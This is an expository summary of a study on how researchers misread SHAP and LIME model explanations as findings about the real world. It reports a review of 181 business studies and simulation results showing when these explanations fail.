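*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* examines what researchers conclude from explanations when nobody is trying to deceive them. It reviews 181 business studies that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME to see whether they treated an explanation of a model as evidence about the world, for example by concluding that a feature with positive SHAP values makes customers more likely to leave. Of these studies, 94% used SHAP and 13% used LIME.

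They found this in 42.5% of the studies. The rate was 16.1% among the 56 studies in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest. Human coders and a language model classified the studies, and the reviewers resolved the disagreements.

Drawing a conclusion about the world from local explanations takes two steps, either of which can fail. The researcher first combines the explanations into a general account of the model. For the curve x² on [−1, 1], the local slopes average 0 and their absolute values average 1, but a reader cannot tell from either average that the output falls on the left and rises on the right. The researcher then assumes that the model matches the world, but Eshbaugh's *Faithful to What?* showed that a surrogate's agreement with a model does not guarantee its agreement with the true outcomes.

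To test how often these conclusions would be right, the researchers simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each. They varied the number of features, the correlation between them, and the numbers of curved terms and interactions. For each dataset, they trained several kinds of model and explained the best one. They then checked whether the explanations gave the right direction for each feature's effect and ranked the features correctly by importance.

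The explanations did well on average, and SHAP did better than LIME, but both failed badly on some datasets. In the worst cases, LIME gave the right direction only about half the time, no better than chance, and the rank correlation between SHAP's estimates and true importance fell to about 0.5. A researcher with real data would not know whether hers was one of these datasets.

High accuracy did not prevent these failures, because equally accurate models can use different features. The researchers took the ten best models for each dataset, all within three percentage points of one another in accuracy, and ranked each model's features by SHAP. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Correlated features were the main cause of misleading explanations, since a model can use one in place of another with little loss of accuracy.

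The test of importance may overstate LIME's accuracy. It compares LIME's ranking for the trained model with LIME's ranking for the true function, so it does not detect an error that LIME makes on both. If the kernel width canceled an important feature's coefficient, as in Garreau and von Luxburg's linear example, the feature could disappear from both rankings, and the rankings would still agree.

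In the same study, feature rankings were more likely to be right when equally accurate models gave similar ones, so disagreement between models is a practical warning sign. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. Agreement was a much weaker guide to the direction of an effect, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.22. Averaging explanations over several models or repeated runs helped a little, but the bad cases remained.

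The researchers recommend using SHAP and LIME to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite a study that used SHAP to find features that might affect restaurants' survival, then estimated those features' effects with causal forests, a method designed for that purpose.
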